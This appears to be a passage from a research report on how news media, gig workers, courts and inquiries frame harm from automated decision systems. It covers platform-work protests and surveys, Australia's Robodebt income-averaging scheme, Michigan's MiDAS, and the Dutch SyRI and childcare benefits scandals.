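The codebook had six frames: AI as humanity's salvation or ruin, progress, economic consequences, scientific uncertainty, ethics, and public accountability. Coders could record several in one article. To check that they were applying the definitions in the same way, Zai and colleagues had them code the same 110 articles and calculated a kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of cases in which coders agree and $k$ is the number of categories, the version they used is

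$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Kappa is 0 if coders agree only as often as they would by guessing at random ($1/k$ of the time) and 1 if they always agree. For frames, kappa was 0.70. With ten options (three of the frames had favourable and unfavourable versions, and there was an "other"), this means coders agreed about 73% of the time. That is normal for such work, but it means a gap of a few percentage points between two countries' newspapers may be noise.

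The progress frame made up 35.5% of all the frames coders found, and the ethics frame was the rarest. Journalists voiced 62.6% of the frames, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Ordinary citizens and interest groups voiced hardly any. Speakers from civil society were also the most critical, so coverage might well look different if reporters quoted more of the people affected by automated decisions.

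The study provides little information about domination, error and labour disputes. Its codebook puts the technology's flaws under scientific uncertainty, bias under ethics, and calls for regulation under accountability. The study also pools the results from the four countries.

Zai and colleagues then used software to sort the words in the same articles into 100 topics, which they matched to the frames. The software found mostly unfavourable views of progress and the economy, whereas human coders had found mostly favourable ones. It also counted politicians as the most frequent speakers, at 32.8%, partly because it included people who were the subject of a sentence even if the article didn't give their views. Comparing a hand-coded study of one country with an automated study of another is therefore unreliable.

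### Gig work in the newspapers

*Contrasting discourses* (Rautajoki, 2024) applies the same categories to coverage of platform work in two countries. It analyses 219 articles from 2017 to 2021 in two business newspapers, Germany's *Handelsblatt* and Finland's *Kauppalehti*. The table shows the categories most relevant here, each as a share of all the labels given to passages in that newspaper. A passage could have more than one label.

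| Subject of the passage | *Handelsblatt* | *Kauppalehti* |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' rights, social security, legal status | 17% | 12% |
| Employee or self-employed | 12% | 9% |
| Income | 12% | 6% |
| Trade unions | 8% | 4% |
| Laws and regulation | 8% | 14% |
| Effects on the labour market and society | 8% | 14% |
| Power relations | 6% | 5% |

The first four rows correspond roughly to the labour-dispute frame and together account for 48% of the German labels and 31% of the Finnish ones. Power relations, the category closest to domination, makes up a small and almost equal share in both newspapers. *Handelsblatt* called platform workers a new precariat and day labourers, while *Kauppalehti* wrote more about flexibility and entrepreneurial spirit. On this evidence, the two papers disagreed about whether there was a labour problem, and neither paid much attention to unaccountable power.

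The search terms may explain part of the gap. The most common German term was "Crowdwork", which is likely to turn up passages about workers, while the most common Finnish term, the word for "platform economy", is likely to turn up passages about the economy. Some complaints about power may also have been counted under other categories. Rautajoki's example of a passage on regulation, from a Finnish business newspaper, describes platform workers as too often at the mercy of faceless, discriminatory algorithms, which is also a clear complaint about domination.

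In *Representing a Gig Economy*, a study for the British think tank the Autonomy Institute, Alnahed and Hester (2024) examined which workers got attention in *The Times*, *The Sun* and *The Guardian* in March and April of 2020 and 2021. Couriers appeared in 52% of the 2020 stories and drivers in 22%. In 2021, couriers appeared in 46% and drivers in 50%, and care workers had almost disappeared from the coverage. The samples contain only 23 and 26 stories, so a single story changes a figure by about 4 percentage points.

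Alnahed and Hester left out stories about strikes and the court rulings on Uber because these would have tilted the sample further towards drivers. That was sensible for their question, but it removed the stories most likely to frame events as a labour dispute. Much of the remaining 2021 coverage was about passengers who assaulted drivers, for example after refusing to wear a mask. In those stories the wrongdoer is a customer, not the platform or its software. Of the newspapers in the 2020 sample, only *The Guardian* took a negative tone towards companies.

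*Old Media, New Gigs* (Pangrazio, Bishop and Lee, 2023) examines 426 articles published in three Australian newspapers between 2014 and 2019. The recurring subjects were who the workers are, their conditions, their rights, resistance and regulation, and disruption. The newspapers disagreed on a lot, but all three presented the gig economy as an unavoidable stage in the relationship between capital and workers. This assumption matters for remedies because there is little point in asking who should control a system if nobody could have chosen otherwise.

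### The missing comparison

Broader international studies address other questions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It finds that the risks the media prioritise differ between countries, and also between left- and right-leaning American outlets. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists earlier comparisons, including one of reporting in China and the United States and another, by Marenco and Seidl, of how newspapers in eight European countries covered the digitisation of work. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (Al-Zoubi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compares Al Jazeera English, CNA and CNN, but uses only 44 stories, all about AI in journalism.

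None of these studies sorts coverage into domination, error and labour dispute, and none applies a single codebook to newspapers in Japan, South Korea, China and India. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) proposes four shared categories to make results easier to compare: conceptualisation, newness, user experience and evaluation. Shared categories like these would help, though researchers interested in blame and remedies would have to divide "evaluation" much more finely.

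### What platform workers protest about

The evidence on protests is easier to compare because one team has used the same codebook worldwide. Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective*, identified 1,271 protests by ride-hailing and delivery workers between January 2017 and August 2020. They searched GDELT, a database that monitors and translates news in over 100 languages, and collected 385,364 articles. After removing duplicates and irrelevant articles, they coded 2,023 by hand. They counted strikes, mass log-offs from an app, demonstrations, lawsuits and steps such as founding a union.

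Europe had 30% of the protests, Asia 27%, Latin America 19%, North America 16%, Africa 5%, and Australia and New Zealand 3%. Meal delivery accounted for 54% of them and ride-hailing for 43%. The table shows the share of protests in each region that had each cause, and a protest could have several causes.

| Region | Pay | Employment status | Health and safety | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
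| Europe | 62.1% | 30.1% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| Asia | 74.9% | 5.7% | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| North America | 59.6% | 37.1% | 14.8% | 5.0% |
| Latin America | 50.4% | 13.3% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Africa | 67.2% | 4.7% | 34.4% | 6.3% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 65.7% | 40.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| All | 63.4% | 20.2% | 19.1% | 5.7% |

Pay is the most common cause of protest in every region. The share of protests over employment status varies far more, from about 5% in Africa to 40% in Australia and New Zealand (only about 14 protests). The share over health and safety depended heavily on the pandemic, rising from 11.1% before 2020 to 53.2% in 2020.

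Status disputes are most common where workers most often go to court. Lawsuits made up 38% of protests in North America, 34% in Australia and New Zealand and 21% in Europe, but only 2% in Asia. The two measures partly overlap, because a lawsuit about status counts as a protest about status. Established unions also took part in half the protests in Australia and New Zealand and in about 4% of those in Asia.

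Umney and colleagues found that the causes of protests tend to cluster in two groups. They call pay, working hours and running costs distributive, and employment status, union representation, health and safety, and deactivation regulatory. Lawsuits and established unions are more common in protests over regulatory causes, and strikes are more common in those over distributive causes. Once the researchers account for who protested and how, Asia does not differ significantly from Australia and New Zealand in regulatory protests. An Indonesian driver may therefore care about employment status as much as an Australian one but have fewer ways to fight over it, though the comparison can't establish this because it includes only about 35 protests in Australia and New Zealand.

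Differences between sectors are smaller. Ride-hailing protests were slightly more likely than meal-delivery protests to be about regulation, possibly because Uber disrupted an existing taxi trade. Protests at courier services tended to have distributive causes, but they account for only about 1% of the protests.

Deactivation appears in 5.7% of cases, about 72 protests. Umney and colleagues conclude that algorithmic control is a weak motive in every region and that scholars have paid it too much attention relative to pay. The first conclusion is stronger than the data support, because their list of ten causes includes deactivation but has no entry for secret ratings, unexplained allocation of orders or false results. A strike over a pay formula that drivers are not allowed to see is counted under "pay". No category covers the error frame, and domination can be recorded only when someone loses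 an account. The data do show that workers who protest nearly always want more money or better terms, whatever else they want.

### What gets lost on the way into the dataset

A protest has to make the news before anyone can count it. Suppose that one protest in ten in some country is about employment status and the rest are about pay. If journalists report 60% of the status protests, because a court case against Uber is a good story, but only 20% of the pay protests, the share of status protests in the data will be

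$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.25$$

The dataset would show status as the cause of a quarter of protests, two and a half times the true share. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, and they probably differ by country. Umney and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing on many national and local outlets, but they average only about 1.6 articles per protest. WageIndicator's *Leeds Index* describes news reports of such protests as mostly incomplete, with little background. A reporter with three sentences for a strike will probably mention pay and leave out the ratings system.

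Because China restricts reporting on labour unrest, the researchers added 160 Chinese protests from a strike map kept by China Labour Bulletin, a labour-rights group. If all 160 are in the final data, they make up nearly half of the Asian protests. A map of strikes will contain few lawsuits, so the source may help explain why Asia appears to have so many pay disputes and so few status disputes. Averages for Asia are also a poor guide to Japan or South Korea.

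The team has continued to collect data, and WageIndicator puts the total at almost 2,000 protests since January 2017. The public can now search the collection online, according to Leeds University Business School's *Updates on the Leeds Index project*. The regional figures above stop in August 2020, so the first months of the pandemic heavily influence them.

### What delivery workers say when someone asks

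The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, interviewed about 3,000 delivery workers in 2019 and 2020 in Argentina, Chile, China, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco and Ukraine. *Delivery workers, trapped in an algorithmic system* (Rani, Dhir and Gobel, 2022) reports the results. Interviewers mostly approached people outside restaurants and at other waiting points, so the samples aren't representative of each country's delivery workers. Platform work was the main source of income for 90% of respondents.

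Software controls much of these workers' day. About 65% said their rating affected how much work they got, and a similar share said their acceptance rate did. They typically had 10 to 40 seconds to accept or refuse an order. Almost half said they could not refuse or cancel orders without consequences, most often a fine (34%) or a suspended or closed account (30%). One Uber Eats courier in Mexico lost access for three days after cancelling an order that was too far away.

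Complaints of error were less common. About 28% of workers thought their rating did not accurately reflect their work, rising to 43% in India. They blamed slow restaurants, traffic and customers. A courier in Mexico said some customers give bad ratings to get a refund and eat for free. Workers also had little opportunity to contest a rating, which is a problem of power as well as accuracy.

These answers make control by software look far more important than the protest data do. This is partly because the ILO asked about ratings and penalties, while protesters raised their own demands. Workers who say a rating affects their work are also not necessarily complaining about it, and the word "trapped" comes from Rani and colleagues. About 15% of respondents had had an account deactivated, but most of those closures lasted a week or less, which may be why so few protests are about deactivation.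 However, the survey will also have missed many people whose accounts had closed permanently, because they were no longer waiting outside restaurants.

Pay and control are also hard to separate. Several respondents said the platform stopped sending them orders when they were close to a bonus target. One, who worked for Swiggy in India, said this had happened several times. This courier has lost money, suspects the software is working against them and can't find out whether it is. The protest dataset would record a strike over lost bonuses as a pay dispute.

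### From coverage to opinion

Most newspaper readers are not couriers and know the apps mainly as customers, if at all, so their view of a harm may differ from both the newspapers' and the workers'. An Australian survey from July 2017, the middle of the period that Pangrazio and colleagues studied, allows a rough test. In *Sceptics or supporters?*, Healy, Pekarek and Vromen (2020) analysed 801 responses. They found that 71% of respondents thought gig work was great for people who want a flexible schedule, but only 13% thought it left workers financially secure, while 42% thought it did not. Overall, half viewed gig work favourably and 6% unfavourably.

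The newspapers covered rights, resistance and regulation at length, but the public was mostly relaxed about gig work except about money. Healy and colleagues note that stories about low pay were circulating at the time and may have influenced people, but the survey did not record what respondents had read. People who had used a platform were about 15 percentage points more favourable than others on flexibility and careers, but no more favourable on financial security. The survey had no question about ratings or closed accounts, so it does not show whether Australians would have seen a problem of power there.

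News coverage of AI in general seems more positive than its audience. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes a study in which Carma, a media-monitoring firm, analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets. Carma classed 57% of the coverage as positive and found that the media overstated public excitement in most markets. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma sells this kind of analysis, so its figures deserve some caution, but they fit Pew's finding that few people are mainly excited about AI.

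Newspapers can also change how they describe the same events. In 2016, Australian coverage of Robodebt mostly presented the people who received debt notices as cheats, but by 2023 it presented them as victims, according to an analysis of 42 articles reported in Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*.

If a country's newspapers write about unaccountable algorithms while its couriers march for higher pay, perhaps only journalists and academics care about the algorithms' power. But the couriers may care about it too and put pay first because they can bargain over it, or they may have complained about the app to a reporter who wrote down only the pay claim. Counting more articles or marches won't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to ask couriers an open question about what is wrong and code their answers with the codebook used for the newspaper articles. The ILO's interviews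 included open questions in eleven countries, but Rani and colleagues quote individual answers without sorting them by frame.

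## Australia: welfare debts calculated by averaging income

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many of which had never happened. It ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Activists on Twitter coined the name. Critics cited by the Australian think tank Per Capita (2023) consider it misleading because it suggests an advanced robot that learns from data, whereas the system was a simple program that followed fixed rules.

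### How the scheme produced a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's payments agency. By law, each payment depends on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only what people earned over a longer period, usually a year.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final compensation settlement, describes how the scheme combined the two sets of records. The software took a person's income from the tax data and spread it evenly over a set period, which is called income averaging. It then compared the resulting fortnightly figure with the earnings the person had reported. If the two differed, the person had to send in information explaining the gap, or the department would decide that they owed a debt. The department could then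 deduct the money from later benefits, take it from a tax refund or recover it from a bank account.

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in all. They then lose the job, claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully report no earnings. Averaged over the whole year, their income is

$$\frac{\$26{,}000}{26} = \$1{,}000 \text{ a fortnight}$$

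To see what this does to their benefits, take an invented benefit that pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. If $y$ is the fortnight's income, the payment is

$$P(y) = \max\bigl(0,\; 500 - 0.5 \times \max(0,\; y - 100)\bigr)$$

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct payment for that income | $500 | $50 |
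| Total for 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Alleged overpayment | $0 | $5,850 |

The person was entitled to all of the $6,500 they received, so the whole debt is false. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Students are especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Someone who hid $2,000 of earnings in one fortnight on benefits and earned nothing else all year would have an average fortnightly income of $77, too low to reduce the benefit in this invented example.

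The mistake was to treat an assumed income as a real one. Repairing the code would not have fixed this, because the software did the division correctly and worked as its designers intended.

Recipients then had to prove that they did not owe the money. Clients of Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, described searching for old payslips and bank statements, and some did not know that Centrelink had sent debt collectors or was taking money from their payments. A false debt could therefore stand because someone had lost a payslip or never seen the letter. According to Beach, the government claimed at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them.

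### From cheats to victims

Ministers initially described the people receiving these debts as the wrongdoers. In January 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In the summer of 2016, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, told alleged debtors on the television programme *A Current Affair*, "We'll find you. We'll track you down", and said they might go to prison.

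This is a complete frame in Entman's sense, but it isn't one of the three that describe harm from automated decisions. The problem is fraud, the cause is dishonest claimants, and the remedy is to recover the money and punish the claimants. Software appears only as the tool that catches them. According to a summary by Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT, the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt found that welfare fraud was minuscule and that politicians had encouraged the public to think otherwise.

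The study of 42 news articles that traced the move from "cheats" to "victims" also found that by 2023 journalists were much more likely to quote people who had received the debts, Scimex reports. The researchers credit the change to advocacy and the inclusion of these people's experiences. But the commission's final hearings and report, also in 2023, made it hard to keep calling the scheme's targets cheats. Comparing two years also can't show when the coverage changed. The word "victims" is ambiguous too, since it could refer to victims of a wrong calculation or of an abuse of power.

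*Beyond the fast and the furious* (Coatney, 2025) covers the years in between, analysing 500 articles and videos published between 2015 and September 2024. Coatney's search keywords centred on Robodebt and journalism, so the sample favoured items in which journalists discussed their own work, and she did not count frames. Still, her examples show that some reporters challenged the government's account almost immediately. In 2016 *Hack*, a youth programme on the public broadcaster ABC, reported that Centrelink was open to accusations of bullying because it was recklessly naming debts in the hope that people would pay rather than go through an arduous review. This early complaint was about power as well as error. By 2017 *A Current Affair*, which had broadcast Tudge's threat, was running items about "innocent people in the firing line".

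Meanwhile, the government tried to influence the coverage. Tudge's media adviser told the royal commission about a strategy to place more favourable stories in *The Australian* and the tabloids. After the blogger Andie Fox wrote in early 2017 about feeling "terrorised" by Centrelink, the minister's office gave journalists details of her tax history. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, found that intimidation had kept most victims' stories out of the media. Early news coverage is therefore poor evidence of what recipients thought was wrong.

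### What the Twitter campaign objected to

On Twitter, recipients and their supporters had more control over how they described the scheme. The hashtag #NotMyDebt, which first trended on 26 December 2016, frames the debts as errors. RealKM's *NotMyDebt* (2019) records that the volunteers behind it also wrote of their concern about the "injustice" of the scheme. Their website collected people's stories and advised them on how to appeal.

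*Dynamics of a Scandal* (Bruns, Moon and Dehghan, 2017) found more than 300,000 tweets about the affair from January and February 2017 alone. It describes debt notices that were wrong and channels for disputing them that were unclear or overloaded.

Dehghan and Bruns later traced the campaign up to the royal commission in *The rise of robodebt*, published in The Conversation. At first, about 100 accounts wrote roughly half the posts. By late 2018, Robodebt had grown from an administrative issue into a major political one, and users were calling for a royal commission. From early 2019, more supporters of the opposition Labor party joined in and presented the scheme as a failure of the conservative Coalition government. In the Coalition's last years in government, a third group blamed its policies as well as Centrelink.

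Calling the scheme an administrative failure fits the error frame fairly well, because the remedy is better administration. Calling it a political failure blames those who chose the scheme and kept it running, as in the domination frame. But the description changed partly because different people were speaking. In a 2025 article in *Social Media + Society*, Bruns and four colleagues group accounts by how similarly they behave. The early activists mostly retweeted and addressed one another. Many of the accounts that became prominent later retweeted Labor politicians and trade unions and directed their tweets at ministers. Labor supporters had an electoral reason to blame the government, so their arrival doesn't show that the original campaigners had changed their minds. The complaint was about benefits rather than work, so the unions' involvement did not make this a labour dispute.

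### From repayment to misuse of office

In 2019, Victoria Legal Aid challenged the scheme in the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato. The national government accepted that it could not lawfully establish her debt solely by averaging tax data. It consented to court orders on that basis, so the case never went to a contested trial on the whole scheme, as BTW Media points out. The government stopped relying on averaging soon afterwards, and in 2020 it announced $721 million in refunds.

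A class action that began on 19 November 2019 claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to, and negligence, meaning that it had carelessly caused loss and distress. Both claims fit the error frame, since the remedies are repayment and compensation for a mistake. The lawyers later also alleged that the government had known it was acting unlawfully. In June 2021, the court approved a settlement of about $112 million.

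The government changed in 2022, and in August the new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission reported on 7 July 2023, making 57 recommendations and calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The new prime minister, Albanese, quoted those words the same day in his statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

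The commission's evidence showed that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal prepared for Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would not change how they assessed income. Morrison had been told weeks earlier that the plan needed new legislation. The commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why that warning no longer appeared.

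Recipients had some protection because they could appeal to a tribunal. Beach notes that the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the government continued to use it against other people. Officials were free to do this because appeals corrected errors only for the people who brought them. The commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty were apparent by the beginning of 2017, almost three years before it ended.

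The commission's documents gave the claimants grounds for a third claim, misfeasance in public office. To prove it, they would have had to show that officials acted unlawfully, knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, and either knew they would probably cause harm or consciously disregarded that risk. The class action, which had begun as a demand for repayment, now also accused officials of abusing their power.

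The court never decided whether any official had committed misfeasance, because the parties settled. Beach, the judge who approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, considered the case stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's problems were well known. Beach wrote that those who had created and promoted the scheme had acted "in contumelious disregard of individual rights", meaning with insolent contempt for those rights.

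The government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including $475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered a claim, according to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. They can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment and receive up to $50,000 for a psychiatric injury. Close relatives and partners of people whose deaths were linked to a debt can also claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028.

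Individual officials have faced fewer consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015, while the proposal was being prepared, and the other misled the ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four, including Morrison. They did not refer the two officials for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

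### Was the harm an error?

The settlement pays nothing to people who answered a notice about a gap in their income by sending in their own records, because officials calculated their debts from those records rather than by averaging. These people had received the same kind of notice as everyone else. One objector wrote that they had suffered "pain and anguish" although they had "done nothing wrong".

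Other people first received a debt calculated by averaging their income, but a later recalculation found that they owed at least as much as the government had taken. They can still receive $1,000 if they show that the original demand caused them a loss. If the harm were only a calculation error, it would be hard to explain why they should receive more than the amount of the error. The settlement makes better sense as compensation for unlawful demands, whether or not the person owed money.

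Error, illegality and domination overlap in Robodebt, but one can occur without another. If Parliament had passed a law allowing income averaging, the debts would have been lawful, though many would still have been based on incorrect earnings. If Centrelink had instead calculated every debt from real payslips, the debts would have been both lawful and correct. Yet it could still have put the burden of proof on people who depended on it for their income, and taken money from them without warning. Little would be wrong with this under the error or illegality frames, but it would still count as domination.

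Some recipients objected to the government's power over them. In Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026), Felicity de Somerville describes how Centrelink took $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017. Neos Kosmos reports that Felicity Button, one of the people who brought the appeal that led to a new settlement, said the government had treated those affected as "second-class citizens". Power to Persuade's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*, a commentary on the commission's report, concludes that people on benefits should "find a way to get political power and cultural influence".

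The royal commission used similar language about Tudge, finding that he had used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. It called this "an abuse of that power", made worse by how much many recipients depended on his department. This is close to Muldoon and Raekstad's account of domination, except that the power came from a minister's access to files and journalists rather than from an algorithm.

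These are the views of litigants, campaigners and a commissioner, and other recipients may only have wanted their money back. The most common of the few objections to the settlement's terms was that the compensation was too low. The evidence suggests that Australians who opposed Robodebt usually began by saying that the debts were false, and that the complaint about power grew as they learned how officials had treated earlier warnings. A false debt is also easier to prove, since a payslip can show that the calculation is wrong, whereas it took a royal commission to establish what ministers and officials had known.

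A similar failure in the United States helps test whether this pattern is specific to Australia. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to detect fraud. A later review by the agency found that about 93% of the fraud findings the software made without human involvement were wrong. It would be natural to describe the harm as error, but claimants in the resulting class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, argued that the state had taken their money without due process, which requires proper notice and a chance to be heard first. The state settled for $20 million. Complaints of error and unchecked power appeared together in both countries, which suggests that the kind of failure matters more than the country. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which also involved false accusations against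 people receiving benefits, is a better test because Australia and the United States share a language and much of their legal tradition.

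## The Netherlands: fraud scoring and dismissals by software

Between 2020 and 2026, Dutch courts ruled on software that scored residents for welfare fraud, on software that shut Uber drivers out of their accounts, and on whether those drivers are employees. In the same period, a scandal over childcare benefits brought down the government. Because these cases cover both welfare and work, the Netherlands is a better place than a country with a single famous case to test whether people in a country describe algorithmic harm in much the same way wherever it happens.

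### SyRI: a secret score

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (risk indication system), was a legal instrument for finding people who might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. From January 2014, two or more public bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files. These included municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and the immigration service. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended the system, lists 17 categories of data that the law allowed SyRI to use, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

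A foundation that handles data for municipalities first replaced names and identity numbers with codes. It then compared the linked files with a risk model. The state told the court that the model awarded points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for less likely ones, and had a preset cut-off. Let $x_{ik}$ be 1 if indicator $k$ is present for person $i$ and 0 if it isn't, let $w_k$ be the points for that indicator, and let $c$ be the cut-off. The system flagged the person if

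$$S_i = \sum_k w_k x_{ik} \geq c$$

Suppose someone claims social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as part of a couple, and their bank balance has risen sharply within a year. If the mismatch is worth 4 points, the increase is worth 3 and the cut-off is 6, the two together produce a flag, though neither would alone. Both indicators resemble examples the government gave, but the points are invented because the real ones were secret.

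The foundation restored the names of people who had been flagged, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which of them to report as worth investigating. A report could stay on a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it. Nobody had to tell the person it was about. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but residents had to ask to find out whether there was a report on them.

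The challenge came from a coalition of civil rights groups, a council representing benefit claimants, an association of psychotherapists and two writers. FNV, the largest Dutch trade union federation, joined them. They challenged the law itself, so they did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone.

The court agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud and that there was a "pressing social need" to do so. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this finding somewhat disappointing. But the court held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

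The main reason was that the state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, because people might adjust their behaviour. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this or see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would make links based on low income or a migrant background. Without access to the model, the court could not tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent this.

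This reasoning is very close to the domination frame, because the court objected to a power that residents could not see, contest or check, and did not find that any score was false. However, the remedy is narrower than that frame might suggest. The judges did not rule out all fraud scoring, and they left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 of the GDPR. A law that disclosed the model and required the government to notify people might have survived. The government did not appeal.

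### How childcare benefits became debts

The childcare benefits scandal involved a different system, run by the tax administration. Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a monthly advance towards its cost, and the tax administration settles the final amount later. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly ordered many thousands of parents to repay money, often tens of thousands of euros.

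Much of the damage came from an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 80%, or €9,600. The parents must pay the remaining €2,400 but can prove they paid only €2,000. Under a proportional rule, they would be entitled to 80% of the €11,600 they can account for, or €9,280, and would repay €320. In such cases, the tax administration demanded the full €9,600. The Council of State upheld this reading of the law for years before abandoning it in October 2019. Officials also refused affordable payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence.

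From 2013, the tax administration also used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. The tax administration had also kept records it no longer needed of people's second nationalities, and had used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The authority called the administration's use of nationality discriminatory and later fined it €2.75 million. In its 2021 report "Xenophobic Machines", Amnesty International reported that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the score was high.

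*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) discusses the scandal alongside Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS as a failure of automated fraud detection. That describes well how applications were selected, but software played a smaller part here than in the other two cases. The all-or-nothing rule was officials' own reading of the law. Officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected the childminding agency those parents used, so a parent could be ruined without the risk model playing any part.

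Gilman argues that individual hearings do little against systemic failures and are essentially useless when the system is a black box. Dutch parents could also lose a hearing when everyone understood the rule. An explanation of the decision doesn't help parents if the highest court accepts that a small shortfall cancels the whole benefit.

### From fraud to the rule of law

As in Australia, public discussion first focused on people cheating the benefits system. In 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher enforcement. In this account, the parents who later received repayment demands were cheats the state had to catch.

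In 2017 the national ombudsman examined how the tax administration had treated 232 families. He criticised the treatment as disproportionately harsh, and the title of his report, "No Power Play but Fair Play", already points to the abuse of power. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, advised it to compensate the families, but her superiors did not act. She is now the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

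After reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, official descriptions became harsher. In November 2019 an advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner found "institutional bias", meaning that officials had presumed whole groups of parents to be guilty. In its December 2020 report, "Unprecedented Injustice", a parliamentary committee concluded that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated, and it held the government, parliament and the administrative courts responsible. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

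The government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax administration in May 2022, mainly in response to findings about a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. A fuller parliamentary inquiry, "Blind to People and the Law", warned in February 2024 that a similar scandal could happen again.

These descriptions grew to include two separate complaints. "Power play" and the failure of the rule of law fit the domination frame, while institutional racism concerns who suffered and why officials suspected them. Removing nationality from the risk model would partly address the complaint of racism but leave the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place. A proportional repayment rule would have spared many parents financial ruin, but the model would still have scored foreigners as higher risk.

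All of this comes from officials, politicians and journalists, so it is weak evidence about the wider public. In the March 2021 election, two months after the cabinet resigned, Rutte's party again won the most seats. The election took place during the pandemic and was about many other things, but the result gives little reason to think most Dutch voters were as alarmed as the parliamentary committee.

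### Paying for injustice and for mistakes

The official aims of the compensation scheme describe the harm as both an injustice and the result of mistakes. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2026), a government progress report, lists recognition of the injustice ("onrecht") done to parents and financial compensation for mistakes made ("gemaakte fouten").

By the end of 2025, the agency in charge had assessed all 69,000-plus applications, according to a government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. About 60% received the minimum, and the average was about €40,400, according to answers to senators published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). Payments under these arrangements totalled just over €1.7 billion, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

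Some of the parents compensated in the childcare benefits scandal were probably not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper *NRC*. People closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. This delayed help for the real victims. The ministry did not explicitly deny the finding but said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. The government doesn't plan to ask for the money back.

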